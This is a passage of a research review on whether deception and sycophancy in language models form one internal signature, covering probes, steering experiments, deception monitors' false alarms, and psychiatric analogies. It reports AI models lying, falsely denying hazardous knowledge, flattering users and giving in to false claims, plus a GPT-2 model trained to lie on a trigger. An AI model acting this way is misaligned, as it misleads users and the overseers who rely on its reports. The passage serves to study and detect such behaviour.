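In one Liars' Bench dataset, a model is asked whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. Denying knowledge is a lie if earlier tests showed that the model knows the answer, and honest otherwise. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Al Zami and colleagues point out that a rule that flags every denial as a lie would have an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

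The opposite rule, which treats every admission of ignorance as honest, would have an AUROC of 0.084. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, five kinds of probe scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on this dataset in Mistral, possibly just because they had learned to associate deception with confident claims and not with "I don't know". The paper instead interprets those scores as a sign that the model represents a direct fabrication and a denial of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways.

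To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the cases in which Llama had replied "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest answers with identical text. They first tried persona directions, which they found by subtracting the model's average activations while it played honest characters from those while it played deceptive ones. The three main persona directions had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72, but the middle 95% of scores from 1,000 random directions extended up to 0.733. Even a random direction could separate the lies from the honest answers somewhat because the questions behind them differed, so comparing the persona scores with 0.5 would have been misleading.

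They then built a direction for knowledge rather than deception. They wrote the same denial after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and took the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets. The table shows how well this direction separated lies from honest answers with the same wording. For Gemma, the lies and honest answers shared only their opening sentence.

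| Model | Highest-scoring persona direction | Knowledge direction | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction worked clearly on Mistral, reasonably on Llama, barely on Qwen and not on Gemma, where the test included only 34 lies. Even where it worked, it may have responded partly to the topics of the questions. Still, the result suggests that a monitor could use a dictionary with no deception feature by combining a feature for knowing the answer with one for denying it.

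Combining directions gave mixed results. On a competition's datasets of deceptive models, a detector that added a persona direction to the knowledge direction averaged 0.657, compared with 0.784 for an ordinary probe. The best entries used more active methods, such as asking the suspect model to judge its own transcript.

With the hazardous-knowledge dataset left out, the direction that transferred best in this study came from sycophantic and anti-sycophantic characters, none of whom was meant to deceive anyone. It averaged 0.936, slightly above the main persona direction's 0.917. Ying and colleagues' sycophantic lies transferred poorly, but those lies involved giving in to a supposed expert on a technical question, whereas playing a flatterer may involve a more general willingness to put appearances before truth. Sycophancy may therefore be too broad a category for either study to settle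 how it relates to lying.

### The case for one shared signature

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) makes the strongest case that different lies share an internal signature. One experiment compared two models. The first, a GPT-2 model, gave correct answers until a trigger made it lie, while the second had learned only the wrong answers. Both produced the same false statements, but only the first had learned the truth, so a difference between them should reflect a conflict between the answer and the model's knowledge, rather than just the answer being false.

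The measure, called residual rank, starts from a table of activations with one row for each token. Every such table has a set of singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which give the strength of its main patterns from strongest to weakest. Residual rank is the share that the eight strongest patterns leave out:

RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The measure was 2.1 to 2.3 times as high when the triggered model lied as when the other model gave the same wrong answers. In three larger chat models, every instructed lie scored higher than the honest answer to the same question. The measure still separated lies from truth when a model invented its own lie to win a bluffing game, and when the prompt told the model to hide the deception.

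However, residual rank depends heavily on length. A text with eight tokens or fewer has at most eight patterns, so its residual rank is always zero. The prompts asking for lies were often longer than the honest ones. Nyoma lengthened the honest prompts for one model with repeated filler, and the lies still scored higher on all 20 questions. Padding with varied text would be a better test, because the nearly identical tokens in repeated filler add few new patterns.

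Nyoma also trained ordinary probes and tested them in progressively less familiar conditions. To compare models with different activation spaces, it represented each activation by its similarity to the model's activations on 48 neutral prompts.

| What changed between training and testing | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| The topic of the questions | 1.000 |
| The language, from English to four others | 1.000 |
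| The family of model | 0.933 |
| The way of asking for a lie | 0.873 |
| Both the family of model and the way of asking | 0.821 |

Transfer between topics was perfect, but every prompt that asked for a lie used the same role-play template, so a probe that detected only the template could have scored just as well. The last two rows are more convincing because the template changed. Transfer between model families was fragile. After Nyoma used filler to match the lengths of the prompts, the score of a probe trained on Qwen fell from 0.96 to almost zero on Phi-3, though the filler may have distorted Phi-3's activations.

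All these lies were false answers that a prompt had requested, either directly or as part of a game. When Nyoma used social pressure instead, Qwen gave in on only 1 of 27 questions, so the experiments could not include sycophantic lies. They also included no omissions. The results support a shared signature for fabrication on request in small models, which fits the broad transfer that Ying and colleagues found among types of truth. They don't show that the signature extends to the kinds of deception on which other probes failed.

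### Sarcasm, acting and other false alarms

A probe that detects all lies should also avoid flagging false statements that deceive nobody. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested this on two published deception probes for Llama 3.3 70B. One was trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest, the other on role-play. Every test case was honest in the sense that the model was openly following harmless instructions.

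| Harmless task | Share wrongly flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Being sarcastic | 87% to 100% |
| Playing "wrong answers only" | 87% to 100% |
| Reciting an actor's deceptive line | 87% to 100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 4% for one probe, 96% for the other |
| Speaking as an alien | Under 36% |
| Paraphrasing or translating a deceptive line | Under 36% |

The probes flagged a line far more often when the model recited it than when it paraphrased or translated it, so they were not simply detecting deceptive wording. They may have responded to playing a part, to false statements, or to both. The results also depended heavily on the training data. The role-play probe flagged nearly all of the medieval peasant's mistaken beliefs, while the probe trained on instructions flagged almost none.

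Gupta and colleagues tested only these two probes on one model, so other probes might do better. Nobody appears to have run the same test on Nyoma's signature. The signature is meant to detect a conflict between a model's knowledge and its output, so sarcasm would be a particularly hard case. Sarcasm and lies both contradict that knowledge, but the listener is supposed to recognize sarcasm.

Deception probes can also flag truthful answers. Natarajan and colleagues describe a prompt that told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. When asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes, the model told the truth. The baseline probe still flagged the answer, perhaps because it departed from what the role called for. A probe built from prompts about overt lies correctly classified the answer as honest.

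### High accuracy with the wrong ingredients

A high AUROC doesn't rule out false alarms like these. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple argument. Let T be 1 if the target concept is present and 0 otherwise, and let N do the same for a nuisance, a different property that tends to occur with it. Compare a pure score with a contaminated one:

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

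Both scores have an AUROC of 1, because every case with the concept still scores above every case without it. Only s₂ changes when the nuisance changes and the concept does not.

When the concept is deception, the nuisance is role-play and α = 0.5, an ordinary honest answer scores 0, an honest role-play answer 0.5, an ordinary lie 1 and a lie told in role-play 1.5. If an engineer sets the alarm threshold at 0.25 because no ordinary honest answer reaches it, the detector will catch every lie but also flag every honest role-play answer, even though its AUROC is perfect.

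Klein measured how much probes for sentiment and occupation respond to attributes that are correlated with their target in the training data. Some of the probes were meant to detect whether a restaurant review praised the service, and they were trained on data containing many reviews in which opinions of the service and the food matched. In one model, nine probes had almost the same AUROC, but changing only what a review said about the food moved their service scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between their scores for good and bad service. When Klein removed the correlation between the two opinions from the training data, most of the systematic effect disappeared.

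The same method would suit deception probes, though Klein did not test any. Researchers could rewrite honest transcripts as role-play, or remove the role-play from deceptive ones, and measure how much the probe's score changes. They could also choose between equally accurate probes by testing them only on cases where the nuisance would predict the wrong label, such as honest role-plays and lies told without a role. Choosing probes this way reduced contamination in most of Klein's settings and lowered AUROC by an average of no more than 0.012. However, researchers must name the nuisance in advance, and a deception probe has many candidates, including role-play, sarcasm, hazardous topics and the words "I don't know".

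## Intervention experiments on sycophancy, and treatment trials

A probe can show that a model's activations differ when it flatters someone, but that difference may have no effect on its behaviour. The probe might only be detecting compliments already in the reply. Researchers can test for an effect directly by steering, which means changing the activations and observing the behaviour. To learn about granularity, they also need to check whether steering can change one kind of sycophancy without changing another.

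### The logic of double dissociation

Neuropsychologists worked out the logic of this test by studying people with brain damage. A stroke can leave a patient able to understand speech but barely able to produce it. The two abilities might be separate, or they might draw on one resource that speaking needs more of, so that mild damage affects speaking first. A second patient who speaks fluently but understands little makes the shared resource an unlikely explanation, because damage severe enough to impair understanding should have impaired speaking too. Together the two patients form a double dissociation. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes this as the gold-standard evidence in cognitive science that two processes are distinct.

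The same reasoning applies to steering. If one direction changes flattery but not false agreement, and another changes false agreement but not flattery, a single mechanism that only varies in strength can't be producing both. Probes can't support that conclusion, because two probes may pick up different traces of one mechanism. The steering test also requires that the unchanged behaviour had room to change, since steering can't reduce flattery in a model that never flatters.

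### Flattery, false agreement and true agreement

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on three behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim even though it answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer. In genuine agreement, it repeats a true claim. In sycophantic praise, it gives the user exaggerated compliments, whether or not the claim is true. The prompts covered simple facts and arithmetic, such as a user's claim that 18 − 12 is 5. The researchers independently varied whether the claim was true and whether praise was present.

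They computed a direction for each behaviour by subtracting the model's average activations without the behaviour from its average activations with it. They then added a multiple of this direction to the activations at one layer to increase the behaviour, or subtracted one to reduce it.

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers (cosine about 0.99), nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (about 0.07), and partly realigned from layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. The table shows how much steering changed the target behaviour and, after the slash, the largest change in either of the other two behaviours. The figures are percentage points, averaged over all layers, including many where steering had little effect.

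| Direction | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

Praise and sycophantic agreement pass the test of separability. Both had room to increase, and adding the direction for one increased that behaviour but hardly increased the other. If the model had one general tendency to please, strengthening it should have increased both. The separation is least clean in Llama, where adding the praise direction also shifted one of the other behaviours by about a fifth as much as it shifted praise.

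It is harder to tell whether the two kinds of agreement are separate, because the unsteered model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. With this design, a single mechanism for agreeing with users would have produced what looks like a double dissociation. Strengthening it would raise false agreement but not genuine agreement, which was already at its maximum. Weakening it would reduce genuine agreement, while false agreement stayed near zero.

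Results on harder questions make it unlikely that both agreement directions control a single tendency to agree. On a set of questions about popular misconceptions, 49.8% of Qwen3-30B's answers agreed with a false claim before steering and 6.2% agreed with a true one. The sycophantic-agreement direction changed its target 4.5 times as much as it changed anything else. For the genuine-agreement direction the ratio was 2.9, although a direction that controlled agreement in general should have changed false agreement more, since it was much more common. In longer conversations, where users pressed a false assumption for up to five turns, the sycophantic-agreement direction made the model give way 0.26 turns sooner on average, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement direction. Neither benchmark is designed to elicit flattery, so the result for praise rests mainly on the constructed prompts.

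These experiments suggest that the model uses at least two directions for agreement, but they don't show which two. Suppose it has a direction A for agreeing with the user and a perpendicular direction T for the user's claim being true. In the simplest case, sycophantic agreement lies along A − T and genuine agreement along A + T. If T is r times as strong as A, the cosine between them is

(1 − r²) / (1 + r²)

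If a truth signal were absent in the early layers and grew to 93% of the strength of the agreement signal, this cosine would fall from 1 to 0.07, much as it does in Qwen3-30B. A dictionary could therefore describe the same activations with features for "agrees" and "claim is false", or with one feature for each kind of agreement. An engineer with the first dictionary would need to combine its two features, because agreement alone is usually harmless.

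A single direction can move several separate behaviours at once, so earlier researchers' success in steering "sycophancy" with one direction doesn't show that it is one thing. Vennemeyer and colleagues argue that a direction averaged over mixed examples overlaps with every kind in the mix. For example, if flattery and false agreement had perpendicular directions of equal length, a direction of the same length halfway between them would push the activations 71% as far along each as that behaviour's own direction would.

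### Facts and opinions in two models

Sycophantic agreement may itself consist of several types, of which Baez and colleagues distinguished two. In factual sycophancy, a model corrects a false claim and then gives in when the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, it declines to endorse the user's view and then adopts it. They generated 3,000 conversations of each type, ended each with one of ten stock objections, and collected replies from Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. After labelling the replies with GPT-5, they kept 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic examples of each type for each model.

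The table shows the AUROCs of probes trained on one type or on both.

| Model | Tested on | Trained on factual | Trained on opinion | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinion | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probes transferred well in Gemma but not in Llama. The difference-of-means steering directions showed the same contrast. The cosine between the factual and opinion directions was +0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama.

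In Gemma, either direction changed either behaviour. Factual sycophancy moved by up to 68 percentage points with its own direction and 64 with the opinion direction, and opinion sycophancy moved by 80 and 82. In Llama, factual sycophancy moved by 22 points with its own direction and 11 with the other, and opinion sycophancy by 59 and 19. The two behaviours were therefore only partly separate in Llama, since each moved between a third and a half as much under the other's direction as under its own, even though the two directions were nearly perpendicular.

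The right granularity may therefore differ from model to model. An engineer who finds that one sycophancy feature is enough for Gemma cannot assume the same for Llama. The comparison covers only two models, which differ in maker, size and training, so it cannot show what causes the difference.

Splitting the concept had some practical benefit in Llama. With one direction built from both types of sycophancy, Baez and colleagues could at best reduce factual sycophancy to 11% and opinion sycophancy to 14% without spoiling too many replies. With two directions at separately chosen strengths, they reached 9% and 7%. Some improvement was likely anyway, because two adjustable strengths offer more settings to choose from. The researchers also searched for the lowest rate of each behaviour separately, so a single setting may not achieve both.

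Wording could explain part of the contrast between the models. A classifier given only the text of Gemma's replies scored 0.97 on factual sycophancy and 0.91 on opinion sycophancy, almost as high as the probes. For Llama it scored 0.88 and 0.84, somewhat further below the probes. In the published examples, Gemma's replies give in on facts and on opinions with much the same phrases, telling the user they are right to object. A probe that detected those phrases would transfer between the two types regardless of what else the model represented. Training the text-only classifier on one type and testing it on the other would show how much of the transfer is possible from text alone.

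Gemma may still represent the two cases differently, even if they share a direction for giving in. Another probe separated factual from opinion sycophancy with an AUROC of 1.00 in both models. It could also separate the two types when the model had not given in, so it was probably detecting whether the conversation concerned a fact or an opinion. A probe's ability to separate two subtypes is therefore a weak reason to give each its own feature.

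### The same components, different directions

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) tested whether sycophancy and false statements, which Pandey calls factual lying, involve the same attention heads. An attention head is a component that collects information from earlier tokens and adds a vector to the current token's activations. The study covered twelve models with between 208 and 5,120 heads each. For each task, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output changed between two sets of prompts, then kept roughly the top √N of N heads. Two unrelated lists of that length would share about one head. The lists for sycophancy and factual lying shared 40% to 87% of their heads across the twelve models. In Gemma 2 2B, they shared 13 out of 15.

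Pandey also ranked heads by a more direct causal measure, copying each head's output from a prompt with a right answer into one with a wrong answer and recording the effect on the reply. By this measure, the two tasks shared 10 of their top 15 heads in one model, 11 in another and only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B.

In five models, many of the heads that ranked highly for agreement about facts also ranked highly for agreement about opinions, but the directions for the two were nearly perpendicular, with an absolute cosine below 0.14.

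These findings are compatible because one head can write different vectors on different inputs. Suppose a head adds 3F when a factual claim is false and 3O when an opinion is contested, where F and O are perpendicular. The head ranks equally high for both tasks, but its two outputs have a cosine of zero. Two separate heads could also write the same direction, so shared components don't imply shared directions, or vice versa.

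Directions matter more than shared heads for a feature dictionary, because the dictionary receives only the sum of what all the heads have written. Representing F and O separately therefore takes two features, however many heads they share. Switching off a shared head could affect both behaviours, so shared heads matter more to someone planning to switch components off.

Pandey also compared the 100 dictionary features that changed most in each task. Sycophancy and factual lying shared between 21 and 41 of these features, depending on the model and layer. In Llama 3.1 8B they shared 41, but sycophancy also shared 24 with a task about whether film reviews were positive. Much of the overlap may come from evaluating statements in general.

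A more basic problem with calling this a circuit for sycophancy is what the prompts contrast. In Pandey's sycophancy prompts, a user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. Pandey compares prompts where the user is wrong with prompts where the user is right, rather than replies that give in with replies that don't. The factual-lying prompts contrast false statements with true ones. Both comparisons therefore isolate whether a proposed answer is false, so a large overlap is unsurprising.

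Removing the supposed sycophancy direction made models more sycophantic. In Gemma 2 27B, agreement with users who were wrong rose from 10.5% to 100%. Removing a direction that represents giving in should lower agreement, so the increase suggests that this direction instead represents the user's mistake.

Switching off the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge. The result also counts against treating sycophancy and factual judgement as one mechanism, though it shows only that sycophancy can change without factual judgement, not the reverse. The heads' role differs between models. Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong user before the intervention, and switching off its shared heads reduced agreement by 61 points.

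Further training can change the behaviour but leave most of this overlap in place. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with wrong users 39% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta made from the same base model with updated training, did so 3.5% of the time, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. A feature that detects a user's mistake would presumably be active in both models, so it would be a poor sign of sycophancy without further evidence that the model was about to agree.

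### Two explanations for a failed transfer

Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on true and false statements barely detect sycophantic lies, which seems to conflict with a shared mechanism. Pandey argues that ordinary probes pick up details peculiar to their training task, so two probes can be nearly perpendicular even when their tasks share a direction that a simple difference of means would reveal. This explanation is plausible because Yoo and Skapars showed that probes for other lies put too much weight on the wrong components.

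The evidence for applying it here is weaker. Pandey cites a transfer AUROC of 0.83 in Gemma 2 2B and at one point attributes it to a small subspace that the tasks share. But the detailed methods describe an ordinary probe trained on the full activations, which should transfer poorly if that explanation is right. The same procedure gave an AUROC of only 0.61 in a small Qwen model.

A simpler explanation is that the two teams labelled different things. Ying and colleagues counted a reply as a positive example if the model abandoned an answer it knew. Pandey counted any prompt in which the user was wrong, regardless of how the model replied. A probe for the user being wrong should transfer well to false statements, but it might not detect whether the model gives in. The transfers also ran in opposite directions, one from truth to sycophancy and the other from sycophancy to falsehood.

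This difference could also explain why Pandey found perpendicular directions for facts and opinions, while Baez and colleagues found nearly identical ones in Gemma 3 12B. A contested opinion can't be wrong in the way a trivia answer can, but a model can defer to the user on either. Scoring Ying and colleagues' sycophantic lies with Pandey's direction would help decide between the two explanations.

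### What successful steering leaves open

A direction or feature can be mislabeled even if it changes a model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started with a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B when the model is prompted to deceive. They ranked the 16,384 features of a dictionary first by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, then by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to small changes in each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. The table shows the effect of switching off 16 features at a time.

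| Features switched off | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest estimated effect on the answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Chosen by direction and strength of activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

An engineer who picks deception features because they resemble a deception probe could end up with features that affect the probe more than the model. Accounting for how strongly each feature activates nearly tripled the effect on answers. Chanin and colleagues' feature for "short" also combined poor alignment with strong activation.

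In a run with 800 statements, switching off the 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the changed answers were not more honest. The features had pushed the model towards answering "True", and a researcher who counted only changed answers could have mistaken this for control over deception. The experiment covers one layer of one model, so the percentages may not hold for other layers or models.

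A model can also respond to a direction that it doesn't normally rely on. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a direction for good and bad outcomes in models playing a text maze game. In each game, an unavoidable wind carried the player to a tile worth plus or minus 15 points, and in half the games a message announced the destination three moves beforehand. In Qwen3-4B, adding the direction changed 3.8% of moves, compared with at most 1% for random directions of the same size. Adding it at six times that strength changed about half of the moves.

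By the usual standard, the direction steers the model. But the real announcements had a much larger effect, changing about 41% of moves when the news was bad and 24% when it was good. If the model used this direction to respond to the news, removing it should have made behaviour after good and bad news more alike, but the measured difference fell just slightly, from 0.313 to 0.303. The removal affected only one layer and the current token, so the information may have passed through other layers or tokens.

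Li and colleagues also tested whether the direction tracked what its label implied. A direction trained on outcomes reported as numbers kept 87% of its advantage over guessing when tested on outcomes reported in words. But a direction trained on games with an announcement kept only 24% in games without one, although the score appeared in the same way in both. The direction therefore reflected how the outcome was conveyed to the model as well as how good the outcome was.

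After training on mazes, the model depended more on the direction. Removing the direction from three layers reduced the difference between moves after good and bad news by 19%, up from 2% before training. The sensitivity to announcements persisted, so the direction's greater effect on behaviour did not make its label more accurate.

The sycophancy experiments need the same checks. Vennemeyer and colleagues' main experiment induced false agreement in a model that showed almost none, so it can't establish whether ordinary sycophancy depends on the same direction. To find out, researchers would have to remove the direction from a model that is already sycophantic and see whether it stops agreeing falsely. To test the label, they could decide beforehand which changes, such as a politer user or a different subject, should not affect the direction's reading.

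### One treatment for several disorders

Transdiagnostic therapy, which gives the same treatment to people with different disorders, is psychiatry's closest counterpart to steering with a single broad direction. The best-known example is the Unified Protocol, a course of cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety, depression and related conditions. Its five core modules teach patients to notice their emotions, think more flexibly, stop avoiding feelings, tolerate physical sensations such as a racing heart, and face situations that provoke strong emotion. Conventional protocols apply similar techniques to a single disorder, such as panic disorder.

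*A systematic review and meta-analysis of transdiagnostic cognitive behavioural therapies* (Schaeuffele, Meine and colleagues, 2024) combined 53 randomised trials with 6,705 participants. Transdiagnostic therapy reduced anxiety and depression by about three quarters of a standard deviation more than the control conditions did, and its effects were comparable to those of disorder-specific CBT. But only eight of the 56 trials identified in the review compared it with disorder-specific CBT. Most of the others used waiting lists or usual care as controls, so they can show that a broad treatment works but not whether a narrow one would have worked better.

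One of the eight trials, at Boston University, enrolled 223 people with panic disorder, generalised anxiety disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or social anxiety disorder. It randomly assigned them to the Unified Protocol, to a protocol designed for their main disorder, or to a waiting list. Assessors who did not know which treatment each person had received rated the severity of the main disorder from 0 to 8. The researchers had decided in advance to call the two protocols equivalent if the whole confidence interval for the difference in improvement lay within 0.75 points of zero.

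Patients on the disorder-specific protocols improved by 0.25 points more (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.75), which only just met the criterion. Six months later the difference was 0.16 (−0.39 to 0.70). The Unified Protocol was completed by 88% of its patients, compared with 69% for the other protocols. The clinic that ran the trial had developed the Unified Protocol, but it had also developed three of the four protocols in the comparison.

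The treatments were equivalent when averaged across four disorders. Each treatment group had only 17 to 27 patients with each disorder, too few to tell whether people with OCD, for example, would have done better with the OCD protocol. Researchers could similarly miss differences between flattery, facts and opinions if they reported only the average effect of a broad sycophancy direction across all three.

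Later evidence points the same way. *Unified Protocol for the Transdiagnostic Treatment of Emotional Disorders in Group Format* (Peris-Baquero and Osma, 2023) followed 533 patients in Spanish public clinics for 15 months and found no significant difference in improvement between the Unified Protocol and disorder-specific CBT. Patients received the Unified Protocol in groups and the specific therapy individually, so the trial can't isolate the effect of breadth. *Comparative Efficacy and Acceptability of Transdiagnostic Psychotherapies for Emotional Disorders* (Cai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for a network meta-analysis, which combines direct and indirect comparisons between treatments.

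### Why a shared response does not prove a shared disorder

In *The unified protocol as an internet-based intervention for emotional disorders*, Schaeuffele, Homeyer and colleagues (2022) gave an online version of the protocol to people with anxiety, depressive or somatic symptom disorders, which involve distressing physical complaints. Subgroup analyses showed comparable effects across the disorders. This doesn't establish that they are a single disorder, because one treatment can help with different conditions, as aspirin does with headaches, fevers and sore joints.

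A treatment can act on a consequence that several disorders share. People with panic disorder, social anxiety and OCD all tend to avoid what frightens them, and exposure may reduce that avoidance whatever its cause. A treatment can also combine several active ingredients. One module of the Unified Protocol might produce most of the improvement in panic and another most of the improvement in depression, just as a steering direction halfway between two others changes two separate behaviours.

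Some of the benefit may come from regular attention and the expectation of getting better, which any therapy offers. The 2024 review by Schaeuffele and colleagues found that transdiagnostic CBT outperformed other active treatments for depression but not for anxiety, which is consistent with such general effects. For the same reasons, the overlap in drug treatment that Dalal and Sivakumar describe is only modest evidence against a distinction between depression and anxiety.

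A difference in response wouldn't prove that two disorders are separate, either. Mild and severe cases of one disorder may need different treatments, so a trial comparing mild panic with severe OCD could find a difference caused entirely by severity. A behaviour's starting rate can confound steering experiments in the same way, and could have done so in the comparison of sycophantic and genuine agreement.

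A closer equivalent of the experiment by Baez and colleagues would give the panic protocol to people with OCD and the OCD protocol to people with panic disorder. If each treatment worked only for the disorder it was designed for, the responses would form a double dissociation. None of the eight trials did this. They compared a broad treatment with a matching narrow one, and those could tie either because the disorders shared a cause or because the broad treatment contained something useful for each. Clinicians would have trouble justifying a deliberate mismatch to their patients, but interpretability researchers can test each steering direction on every behaviour for which they have labelled examples.

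## Evidence from clinics and from safety work

Psychiatrists have to treat patients long before anyone settles where one disorder ends and another begins. Safety teams face a similar problem when a model does something worrying and nobody knows how many kinds of deception are involved. Both can still find out whether a way of dividing cases leads to better decisions.

### Useful without being valid

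Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, argued that psychiatrists conflate the validity of a diagnosis with its utility. Even Robert Spitzer, the main architect of the DSM's third edition, had written of "clinical utility (validity)".

On their account, a diagnosis is valid only if it has a natural boundary. If psychiatrists define it by symptoms, few people should fall between it and its neighbours, or between it and health. If they define it by something more fundamental, such as an extra chromosome, there must be a clear difference at that level. Some people have the extra chromosome of Down's syndrome in only some of their cells, but such cases are rare enough that the diagnosis still qualifies. A diagnosis has utility if it gives useful information about a patient's prognosis and likely response to treatment, or leads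 to testable predictions.

Validity in this sense is all or nothing and the same for everyone, while utility comes in degrees and depends on the user. The concept of schizophrenia may be invaluable to a psychiatrist but of little use to a criminal lawyer. Rival definitions of the same disorder can also be useful for different purposes. Kendell and Jablensky point out that the DSM-IV definition of schizophrenia predicts outcomes well, largely because it requires the illness to have lasted some time, while a much broader definition is better for studying heritability.

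Most psychiatrists use "validity" more loosely and count the course of an illness and its response to treatment as evidence for it. The stricter definition concerns only boundaries, so a dimension such as blood pressure cannot be valid, however well doctors measure it. Kendell and Jablensky accept that a dimensional system would raise its own questions about validity. They also wrote that most of the research needed to look for natural boundaries had not yet been done. Much more has been done since, and the taxometric findings that Haslam and colleagues combined mostly support dimensions.

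The distinction applies well to features. A deception feature whose scores show no gap could still help reviewers find the right transcripts. Kendell and Jablensky also suggest comparing the patients picked out by rival definitions of a disorder. If the groups are almost the same, the category may be valid, but if they only partly overlap, it probably isn't. Engineers could likewise compare the transcripts flagged by the deception features from several dictionaries.

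The analogy is weaker on the source of utility. A diagnosis is useful mainly because of the research accumulated under its name, and schizophrenia has about a century of it. A feature belongs to one dictionary for one model, and retraining either can replace the feature. Evidence about a human-defined concept, such as "hides a failed test", is more likely to remain useful for the next model than evidence about a particular feature.

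### Severity first, then style

Personality disorders are the clearest case of psychiatry changing its granularity. The older manuals divided them into named types, such as borderline, antisocial and narcissistic. Monaghan and Bizumic (2023), in *Dimensional models of personality disorders*, report that a patient who met the criteria for one type was likely to meet the criteria for others, and that between 21% and 49% of patients did not fit neatly into any. The severity needed for a diagnosis also differed between types, so two people who each just qualified for a different type could be unwell to very different degrees.

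ICD-11 starts with severity instead. The clinician judges how much someone's personality disrupts their relationships and their sense of identity and direction, and rates the disorder as mild, moderate or severe. The diagnosis requires only this judgement. Trait descriptions then record the person's style.

DSM-5 kept the named types and put a hybrid alternative in a separate section. In the alternative model, clinicians rate functioning from 0 to 4, with 2 as the threshold, and assess five traits: negative emotion, detachment, antagonism, disinhibition and psychoticism. Unlike ICD-11, the alternative requires at least one elevated trait.

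The evidence favours starting with severity. Monaghan and Bizumic report that overall severity ratings match clinicians' estimates of impairment better than the specific diagnoses do, and that severity seems to indicate outcomes better than type does. The traits are meant instead to help clinicians decide how to treat the person. A deception monitor could likewise first rate how badly a transcript misled the user, then record how much the model omitted, invented or exaggerated.

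But severity and style are hard to separate. One questionnaire measures severity with the statement "Getting close to others has little appeal to me". Another uses a similar statement, "I don't deal with people unless I have to", to measure a trait. Ratings of deception could have the same problem, because well-concealed failures are usually also more harmful.

Much of the research on the DSM-5 traits also relies on a single questionnaire, so some findings about personality may instead reflect how that questionnaire measures it. Monaghan and Bizumic want researchers to use a wider range of measures. Conclusions about deception drawn from a single feature dictionary likewise need to be checked against other dictionaries.

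### Familiarity and usefulness

Monaghan and Bizumic cite several studies in which clinicians supported a dimensional view of personality disorders. Yet clinicians still widely use the named categories. These might work better in a busy clinic, or clinicians might just be used to them.

Asking clinicians which system they find useful would not distinguish these explanations, partly because "useful" is vague. A clinician might mean that the system is quick, that colleagues understand it, or that patients do better. *Clinical Utility as a Criterion for Revising Psychiatric Diagnoses* reports 229 articles published up to November 2002 with "clinical utility" in the title, but identifies only one attempt to define the concept formally, by Kendell and Jablensky.

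Only the last of these shows that the system improves care, and it is the hardest to test. Monaghan and Bizumic call for field trials to test whether dimensional approaches lead to better treatment outcomes than categorical ones. They also recommend teaching the dimensional approach to trainees, whose everyday use of it would provide further evidence. A fair trial would train clinicians equally in both systems, randomly assign which one they use for each patient, and compare the patients' progress. Clinicians' preferences would also be worth recording, because a system can't help patients if clinicians refuse to use it.

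Transcript reviewers who are used to a single deception alarm may also find a profile of twelve scores slow and confusing at first. It would be better to let them practise with both formats before counting the serious cases they find per hour with each.

Institutions can also make a label useful. Health systems use diagnoses to allocate funding and decide how intensive a treatment should be, and Monaghan and Bizumic argue that dimensional systems need similar links to funding. If a hospital cannot claim payment without a named type, the type is useful to the hospital, but that usefulness is not evidence that the type has a natural boundary.

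### What a diagnosis adds to the symptoms

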